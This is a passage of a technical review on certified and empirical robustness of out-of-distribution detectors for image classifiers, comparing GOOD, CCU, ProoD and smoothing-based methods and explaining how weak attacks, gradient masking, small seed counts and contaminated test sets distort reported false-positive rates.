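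The web images used as outliers in training for CIFAR-10 still included objects from its classes, even after Bitterwolf and colleagues had filtered out the CIFAR images themselves. Forcing low confidence in a ball around a picture of a dog also lowers the confidence on legitimate dog images. A quantile version therefore applies the full radius only to the outliers with the lowest loss in each batch and sets the radius ε to 0 for the rest. GOOD₈₀ uses the full radius for 80% of the outliers and GOOD₁₀₀ for all of them. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence on legitimate images was 95.1% for an ordinary network, 64.1% for GOOD₈₀ and 49.6% for GOOD₁₀₀.

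The table gives AUROCs for the version that worked best overall on each dataset. None of the OOD sets listed was used in training.

| Classifier and test accuracy | ε | OOD images | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀, 98.7% | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| | | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| | | Uniform noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
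| SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀, 96.3% | 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| | | Smoothed noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| | | Uniform noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀, 90.1% | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| | | Smoothed noise | 95.1% | 74.1% | 59.4% |
| | | Uniform noise | 95.8% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

On MNIST and SVHN, the uniform-noise rows come close to a proof for the distal test of Stutz and colleagues, which uses the same kind of seed and the same radii. After allowing for rounding, the earlier relation between AUROC and FPR implies that the guaranteed FPR on the 10,000 noise images is at most 1% at 95% TPR and 5% at 99% TPR on MNIST. On SVHN, it is at most 5% and 25% at the same TPRs. The actual figures are probably much lower, because the average upper limit on confidence for noise was 10.0% on MNIST and 10.1% on SVHN, and the lowest possible value with ten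 classes is 10%.

A low confidence limit does not help if legitimate images have low confidence too. On CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ had an average limit of 12.3% on uniform noise, but its clean AUROC was only 95.8%. If the confidences on noise are all close to their average, about 4% of legitimate images must score lower than the noise. A threshold for 95% TPR could still reject most of the noise, but one for 99% TPR would accept most of it.

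For the house-number classifier, smoothed noise was harder to reject than uniform noise. The attack lowered the AUROC to 77.5%, which implies an FPR of at least 18% at 95% TPR. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that house numbers and this noise have similarly smooth features.

The gap between the attacked and guaranteed figures is largest for the letters. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can probably turn some letters into passable digits, and no certificate should exist for those letters.

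Certificates can also show which of two methods is better. On SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 images, while an attack lowered Outlier Exposure's AUROC to 60.2%, so GOOD₁₀₀ is provably better in the worst case on these images. The comparison with ACET remains open because ACET's worst-case AUROC could be anywhere from 0%, its guaranteed value, to 99.4%, its value under attack.

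In another example, GOOD₈₀ limited its confidence in any class to 22.7% for all images within 0.01 of a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee. An attack on the same photograph made the Outlier Exposure classifier overconfident.

IBP can compute limits for larger radii without retraining. On uniform noise, the guaranteed AUROC was still 100.0% for the model trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4, 94.7% for the SVHN model at ε = 0.06 and 95.1% for the CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.03. It fell faster on real images. Doubling the radius for the SVHN model lowered the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 97.3% to 80.6%.

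### CCU: comparing two densities

Certified certain uncertainty (CCU), which Meinke and Hein published before GOOD, does not need to bound the network at all. It fits two Gaussian mixtures, which estimate how common an input is among legitimate images and among outliers. As Bitterwolf and colleagues describe it, CCU calculates

p(y | x) = [p(y | x, in) · p(x | in) + p(x | out) / K] / [p(x | in) + p(x | out)],

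where p(y | x, in) is the output of an ordinary network. When the outlier density p(x | out) is much larger than p(x | in), the result is close to 1/K whatever the network predicts. If the ratio p(x | in) / p(x | out) is at most b throughout a region, the confidence there is at most

(1/K) · (1 + K·b) / (1 + b).

For ten classes and b = 0.1, the upper limit on confidence is 18%. The Gaussian mixtures are simple enough to calculate b for a ball around a noise image. Because b shrinks far from the data, CCU also avoids the growth in confidence that ReLU networks show there. However, Gaussian mixtures cannot distinguish a photograph of a chimpanzee from one of a dog, so the limits are of little use near the training data.

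CCU's balls are also measured with a Mahalanobis distance, so Bitterwolf and colleagues had to enclose each L∞ ball, which is a cube, in an ellipsoid. For an image with 3,072 values and ε = 0.01, the corners of the cube are 0.55 from the centre in Euclidean distance, and the ellipsoid's elongated shape makes the required region even larger. The resulting limits were useless even on uniform noise, where they exceeded the highest confidence on any legitimate test image. Yet the attacks did not lower CCU's AUROC on uniform noise below 100.0% on any of the three datasets, so CCU may be robust to L∞ attacks on noise even though its certificate doesn't prove it.

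### ProoD: a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD has to bound the whole classifier, which limits it to fairly shallow networks. ProoD, introduced in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), needs a certificate only for a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability p(in | x) that an input is legitimate. The combined prediction is

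p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) · p(in | x) + (1 − p(in | x)) / K.

Even if an attack raises the ordinary classifier's confidence to 1, the combined confidence cannot exceed

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · P,

where P is the IBP limit on p(in | x) in the ball. With ten classes and P = 0.3, the limit is 0.37.

Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator on ordinary legitimate images and on the worst-case limits around outliers. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier. The weights of the discriminator's last layer are all negative, so p(in | x) tends to 0 and the combined confidence tends to 1/K along any ray on which a unit in the discriminator's last hidden layer keeps growing.

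A cautious discriminator also gives many legitimate images a low p(in | x), which makes ordinary OOD detection worse. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to the discriminator's logit before training the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds that an input is legitimate by about 20. The constant also weakens the certificate: in the example above, it raises P from 0.3 to 0.90 and the confidence limit from 0.37 to 0.91.

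The table compares methods that train on CIFAR-10 and use outliers from OpenImages, a large photograph collection. The OOD test images come from CIFAR-100, ε is 0.01, and the FPRs are at 95% TPR.

| Method | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Clean FPR | Attacked FPR | Guaranteed FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 87.4% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 65.1% | 84.8% | 100.0% |
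| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 62.9% | 57.1% | 83.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

ProoD matches the accuracy of Outlier Exposure and has a guaranteed AUROC close to that of GOOD₈₀. But the guarantee is practically useless for a system with a fixed threshold. In this test, the proved upper limit on ProoD's FPR was 99.9% on one OOD set, where an attack raised the FPR to 99.7%, and 100.0% on the other three.

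As in the earlier example, the AUROC does not show the failure at the threshold. The limits for nearly all OOD images lie above the threshold, so they cannot guarantee that those images are rejected. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method gives useful limits on the attacked FPR. GOOD's results on uniform noise are an exception for MNIST and SVHN, which Meinke and colleagues did not test as in-distribution datasets.

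ProoD's certificate is weak on uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's AUROC was 99.9% on clean noise and 94.7% under attack, but the certificate guarantees only 35.0%. The discriminator alone reached only 53.8% on clean noise, so most of the ability to reject noise comes from the classifier, which has no certificate. The attacked and guaranteed AUROCs are compatible with any worst-case FPR from about 0.3% to 100% at 95% TPR.

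ProoD can handle larger images and harder tasks than GOOD. On nine types of animal from ImageNet, its accuracy was 97.3% and its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% against flowers, 67.4% against aircraft and 65.7% against cars. The guaranteed FPR was again 100.0% for all three. On CIFAR-100, ProoD's accuracy was 77.2%, while GOOD failed to train properly and stayed below 25%.

The two papers also show why an AUROC measured under attack needs checking. Both attacked the same published GOOD₈₀ model with CIFAR-100 images at ε = 0.01. The attacked AUROC was 48.2% in the 2020 paper and 63.9% in the later one, but the guaranteed AUROC was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.5%. Some of the test images differed, but this can hardly explain a gap of 16 points, so the later attack probably missed many inputs that the earlier one had found. Meinke and colleagues also lowered the AUROC of a published ATOM model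 to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 images at ε = 0.01, although its developers had claimed near-perfect robustness at the larger radius of ε = 8/255.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing does not require bounds on a network's layers. Like ROSS, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, here with standard deviation σ, but it averages the predictions instead of taking their median. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the average cannot change much. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that no averaged class probability changes by more than √(2/π) · r/σ when the input moves a Euclidean distance r.

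With σ = 0.12, an averaged confidence of 0.20 can rise to at most 0.53 within a distance of 0.05. This limit holds for any architecture, but it uses Euclidean distance. Covering the L∞ ball of radius 0.01 in the CCU example requires a Euclidean distance of 0.55, where the possible change in confidence exceeds 1 and the limit is uninformative.

The certificate also applies only to the averaged classifier, and it holds only with high probability because the average comes from a finite sample. Franco and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the network usually has to be trained on noisy images to give useful certificates, which lowers its accuracy on clean images.

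Franco and colleagues' "guaranteed" FPRs for smoothing are not upper limits in the sense used here, because each input gets its own radius instead of a fixed r. This radius shrinks to zero as the averaged confidence falls to 0.5, and inputs at or below 0.5 get a score of 0. An OOD image with an averaged confidence of 0.5 therefore counts as safely rejected, even though a small perturbation might raise its confidence above τ. Some of their L∞ figures are also inconsistent. In one comparison, ATOM has a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% but an attacked AUROC of 62.8% at the same radius, which is impossible if both are correct.

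Their own system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's discriminator and adds a diffusion model that denoises the image in one step before it reaches ProoD's classifier. On CIFAR-10, the FPR at 95% TPR under attack averaged 34.6% over several OOD sets, compared with 86.5% for ProoD. The guaranteed L∞ FPR was 100.0% for both, so the improvement is not guaranteed. The denoiser's randomness makes standard gradient attacks less effective, and a better attack might remove part of the gain. The FPRs that Stoica and colleagues report for ROSS under PGD are likewise lower bounds on the worst-case FPR.

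Other smoothing certificates cover related properties. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) certifies a radius within which perturbing an input cannot produce a confident prediction for another class. Its OOD test measured how often the smoothed classifier was uncertain on 200 photographs of telephones and keyboards. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) computes certified true- and false-positive rates at many thresholds for a detector of faulty products, but warns that too much smoothing noise can hide the fault.

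Recent papers use "certificate" for several other guarantees:

- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces expensive certificates with a cheaper test that may be wrong for individual inputs. It limits the average share of inputs that the test approves even though an attack has changed their label.
- *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies an FPR that evidently counts legitimate inputs flagged as OOD. This rate stayed near 5% when attackers made outliers resemble legitimate data, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.
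- *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) looks for a single limit on how far an attack can move the confidence of models that answer questions about images. Attacks refuted a useful limit in 83 of 84 cases, and it was unattainable in the other. The test concerned right and wrong answers, not OOD inputs.

No certificate of OOD confidence for a larger model came to light from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist.

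### Other seeds and larger distances

Each L∞ certificate above applies to one ball around one seed. Certifying 10,000 random noise images is evidence that more noise from the same generator would give similar results, but an attacker can choose a different kind of image, as the results for smoothed noise show. The certified balls also cover very little of the image box. Two uniform noise images of MNIST size almost always differ by more than 0.6 in at least one pixel, so their balls of radius 0.3 do not touch.

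A larger ε covers more images, but ε can only grow so far. At ε = 1, the ball around any seed contains every possible image, including the legitimate ones, so a classifier that accepts at least one legitimate image cannot have confidence below τ throughout the ball. Its confidence has to rise to τ somewhere between the noise and the photographs, and a certificate at radius ε proves only that this does not happen within ε of the seed.

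## Judging a reported false-positive rate

A low false-positive rate (FPR) may mean that the classifier rejects nearly everything outside its classes, or only that the attack was too weak to find the inputs it accepts. The simplest case is an evaluation with no attack, which is easier to spot in a published figure than a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, CEDA accepted 0.0% of noise images, but 98.3% once PGD searched around them.

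### Too few steps and restarts

Stutz and colleagues varied the settings of their confidence attack on the SVHN house numbers. They changed each pixel value in the test photographs by up to 0.03, so the results are for ordinary adversarial examples, but the lesson applies equally to noise. The table gives the robust error at 99% TPR for CCAT and for an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | CCAT | Adversarial training |
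|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, no backtracking | 2.6% | 38.1% |
| 40 steps | 4.0% | 38.4% |
| 200 steps | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| 2,000 steps | 23.3% | 50.1% |
| 2,000 steps, random start | 5.2% | 51.8% |

All the attacks use momentum, and all except the last start from the unperturbed photograph. After 200 steps, CCAT's measured error is 5.0%, less than a quarter of its error after 1,000 steps. The same 200 steps find most of the adversarially trained network's errors, so a short attack raises CCAT's apparent lead from 27 points to 41. Without backtracking, the attack on CCAT achieves almost nothing. It produces an error of 2.6%, the same as an attack that gets no perturbed image accepted.

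The search is incomplete even though the error hardly changes between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. In their main evaluation, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident result for each photograph. CCAT's robust error was 23.6% under the strongest single attempt but 39.1% in the worst case over all attempts. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so one strong attempt came close to the worst case.

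A convincing test therefore shows that the FPR no longer rises with more steps or more restarts. The tester has to check this for each classifier, because a budget large enough for one can be far too small for another.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to inputs the network would accept, even though the allowed set contains some. This can happen when the confidence is almost flat around the starting point or fluctuates over very short distances. It can also happen when the system rounds or randomises values in a way that makes its gradients useless.

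Suppose that, along some direction, the confidence stays at 0.10, apart from tiny ripples, until every pixel has changed by 0.02, and then climbs to 0.95 when the change reaches 0.025. An attack that starts at zero perturbation moves to the top of the nearest ripple and gets stuck. With ε = 0.03, the ball contains an input that passes almost any threshold, but the attack doesn't find it.

The results of Stutz and colleagues include an example that they do not single out. They attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The table gives the false-positive rate at a 99% true-positive rate. The last row uses the best result from several gradient-free attacks for each image.

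| Attack | Length up to 1.5 | Length up to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD that maximises confidence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| PGD that maximises the loss | 1.9% | 11.3% |
| Gradient-free attacks | 0.8% | 79.5% |

A paper that used only the first attack would have reported near-perfect robustness at both lengths. Two checks expose this problem. The first is to enlarge the allowed set of perturbations. An attacker who may go up to length 3 can also use every perturbation of length 1.5, so the worst-case FPR cannot fall, and doubling the limit normally raises it considerably. An FPR that stays at 0.2% is therefore a warning sign. The second is to run attacks that don't use gradients. These have less information than PGD, so they should usually do worse. If they do much better, the gradients are misleading.

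CCAT shows a milder sign of masking on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.03, confidence PGD gave a higher FPR on perturbed photographs than the gradient-free attacks, as expected (55.1% against 41.6%). At ε = 0.06, the gradient-free attacks gave the higher FPR (79.1% against 64.5%). CCAT's distal FPR of 0.0% comes from PGD alone, so that test is worth repeating with a gradient-free attack. On SVHN at ε = 0.03, PGD gave a much higher FPR than the gradient-free attacks (35.5% against 3.7%), so masking does not seem to affect CCAT everywhere.

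A tester can also set ε to 1 to test the attack itself. The ball then contains every legitimate image, so an attack that leaves the FPR well below 100% has missed inputs that the detector accepts, as happened with Sehwag and colleagues' "confidence-calibrated" detector.

### Attacks aimed at the wrong score

A strong attack can still give a misleadingly low FPR if it optimises something other than the score that decides acceptance. Stutz and colleagues also attacked CCAT's SVHN classifier with PGD that maximises the cross-entropy loss, using 200 steps and 50 restarts. This attack raised the error to 94.9% without a threshold, but its FPR was 0.0% at the threshold for 99% TPR. The PGD attack that maximises confidence had an FPR of 35.5% at the same threshold.

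The loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so an attack can raise the loss without making any wrong class likely. With ten classes, a true class at 0.001 and nine wrong classes at 0.111 give a very high loss and a wrong label, but the confidence is only 0.111, so the threshold rejects the image.

Detectors that inspect hidden layers call for a different objective. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, introduced the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA), which perturbs a batch of images until their activations look like those of legitimate images. It compares the two sets by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For layer i, the squared MMD is

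average of k(a, a′) + average of k(n, n′) − 2 · average of k(a, n),

k(u, v) = exp(−‖F_i(u) − F_i(v)‖² / (2σ_i²)),

where a and a′ are attacked images, n and n′ are legitimate images, F_i(u) is the output of layer i, and σ_i sets the distance at which two outputs count as similar. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the MMD is zero, apart from sampling error. PGD minimises the sum of the MMDs over all layers. To make ordinary adversarial examples, SIA adds a loss that pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class.

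The attack had to cover all layers. When Kaya and colleagues attacked only the fifth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a detector at that layer flagged 3% of the attacked batches, but one at the fourteenth layer still flagged all of them.

They then tried SIA on ReAct, an OOD detector that caps the activations in the last hidden layer before it computes the energy score. With CIFAR-10 as the legitimate data and images of house numbers as the OOD data, ReAct's FPR at 95% TPR was 19%. After SIA changed each pixel value in the OOD images by at most 0.01, the FPR rose to 95%.

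If a detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of legitimate images, an attack that imitates those images perfectly should produce a false-positive rate of 95%, because the detector cannot distinguish the two groups. An attack that maximised the energy score directly could produce a higher rate, because it could give the OOD images higher scores than typical legitimate ones.

SIA also weakened four detectors of ordinary adversarial examples, although it was not tailored to their scores. Their FPRs at 95% TPR ranged from 34% to 83% under PGD and from 88% to 95% under SIA. Starting SIA from noise images and having it imitate legitimate photographs would be a much harder test for the Mahalanobis and LID detectors than the attacks that produced their low distal FPRs.

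### Attacks on a classifier and a detector together

Some systems reject an input if the classifier's confidence is too low or a separate detector flags it, so a distal adversarial example has to pass both checks. Attacks usually maximise a weighted sum of the two objectives, but they may keep improving a score that already passes and use up the permitted perturbation before the other score passes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

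They propose two remedies for ordinary adversarial examples, where the conditions are a chosen wrong label and a pass from the detector. Selective PGD works on the label until it is the chosen one, then on the detector's score, and switches back whenever the label is lost. Orthogonal PGD also removes the part of each step that would affect the other objective. If a is the gradient of the objective that the attack is working on and b is the gradient of the other, it steps along

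a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) · b.

For example, let a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1). A small step along a lowers the other objective, because a · b = −2. The formula gives (2, 2), which still raises the current objective and leaves the other unchanged to a first approximation.

Bryniarski and colleagues re-attacked four published detectors, three on CIFAR-10 and one, the steganalysis detector, on ImageNet. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen label and passed the detector, with ε = 0.01 and a threshold that flags 5% of legitimate images. The last column uses the more successful of the two remedies.

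| Detector | What it examines | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Activations linked to patterns planted in training | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations in the dense layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement between two related networks | At most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

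The 83% against Dense Layer Analysis comes from selective PGD, and orthogonal PGD reached only 37%. Neither attack is best against every detector, so a tester should run both. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the rest because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier. They also replaced a rounding step with a differentiable approximation, which removed one source of gradient masking.

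They warn against applying their method blindly to future defences, because an attack has to suit the design of the defence. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, a 2024 paper, describes how a defender can respond by training the detector on adversarial examples that attack it. A low FPR for such a detector needs the same checks as one for any other detector.

### Too few seeds

Suppose a strong attack fails on all of 1,000 noise seeds. If it would succeed on a share p of all seeds from the same generator, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^1000. That probability is 5% when p is 0.3%, so the result rules out rates above 0.3%, but only with 95% confidence. In general, if the attack fails on all m seeds tested, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/m.

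| Seeds, none accepted | Upper limit on the FPR (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.3% can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, 1,000 attempts from independent seeds have a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single success is enough, a test with 1,000 seeds is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can submit thousands of images.

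Ten restarts on each of 100 seeds make the attack stronger, but the sample size is still 100. Rounding can also hide a few acceptances, so a report should give the counts. For example, 4 acceptances out of 10,000 appear as 0.0% in a table with one decimal place.

The upper limit applies only to the attack the tester ran. If that attack finds an accepted image for only a quarter of the seeds that have one nearby, the limit on the worst-case FPR after 1,000 failures is 1.2%, four times as high. Neither limit includes the sampling error in the threshold τ.

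### Test images that show a known class

All the faults so far make the FPR too low. A contaminated test set usually makes it too high, because some of its supposedly OOD images show objects that the classifier correctly recognises. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the main OOD test sets for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, ignoring unclear cases.

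| Test set | Images that show an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the categories themselves overlap. For example, Places has a category "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In other cases, a picture happens to contain an object from an ImageNet-1K class, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife or a zebra in a picture that illustrates stripes.

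Let q be the share of contaminated images and A the share of them that the classifier accepts. The measured FPR is then

q · A + (1 − q) · (true FPR).

Suppose a classifier tested on Places accepts 80% of the contaminated images and 20% of the true OOD images. Its measured FPR is 55.7%. A better classifier that accepts 90% and 10% respectively has a measured FPR of 57.6%, so the test ranks it below the first. In a real case reported by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer was confident about a photograph of a flying fox because it recognised the oranges in the background, and this counted as an error. A weaker network classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and its rejection of the image counted as a success.

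Removing the contaminated images lowered the transformer's FPR at 95% TPR on every test set examined. On Species, it fell by 25.6% with the largest softmax probability as the score and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis score. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the "false positives" on Species showed an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

Their replacement, NINCO, contains 5,879 images from 64 classes, and they checked every image by eye. They argue that automatic filtering cannot replace this check, because it would need a detector that already solves the problem. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger human-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. The same paper still recommends ImageNet-O, although the 2023 inspection found that about a fifth of it was contaminated.

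Noise seeds avoid this problem as long as ε is too small for the attack to turn the noise into a recognisable object. A clean set of photographs does not replace noise seeds. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple synthetic images, like those a faulty camera might produce, and many failed to reject them, especially methods that did well on natural photographs.

### What a report must state

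A reader needs the details in the table below to interpret an FPR. The right-hand column gives them for CCAT's distal FPR of 0.0% on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues' main text describes the distal attack in one sentence, which covers the seeds, the radius and the objective. Where that sentence gives no figure, the table shows the settings of their confidence attack on photographs.

| Detail | CCAT on CIFAR-10 |
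|---|---|
| Seeds | Uniform random images |
| Allowed set | L∞ ball with ε = 0.03, inside the image box |
| Objective | Highest probability of any class except an assigned "true" one; the released script includes every class |
| Steps | Not given for noise; 1,000 for photographs |
| Restarts | Not given for noise; ten random starts and one unperturbed start for photographs |
| TPR and its definition | 99% of correctly classified clean images, which gives τ = 0.40 |
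| Sample size for τ | The correctly classified images among 1,000 held-out ones, or about 900 |
| Number of seeds | Not given for noise; 1,000 photographs |
| Worst case or average | Not given for noise; worst case over all attacks and restarts for photographs |

The missing details matter because the bound on the FPR depends on the number of seeds. If the attack used 1,000 seeds, zero acceptances put the FPR for this attack below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If it used 100, as in the released example script, the bound would be 3.0%. The number of steps could matter even more, as it did for CCAT on SVHN photographs.
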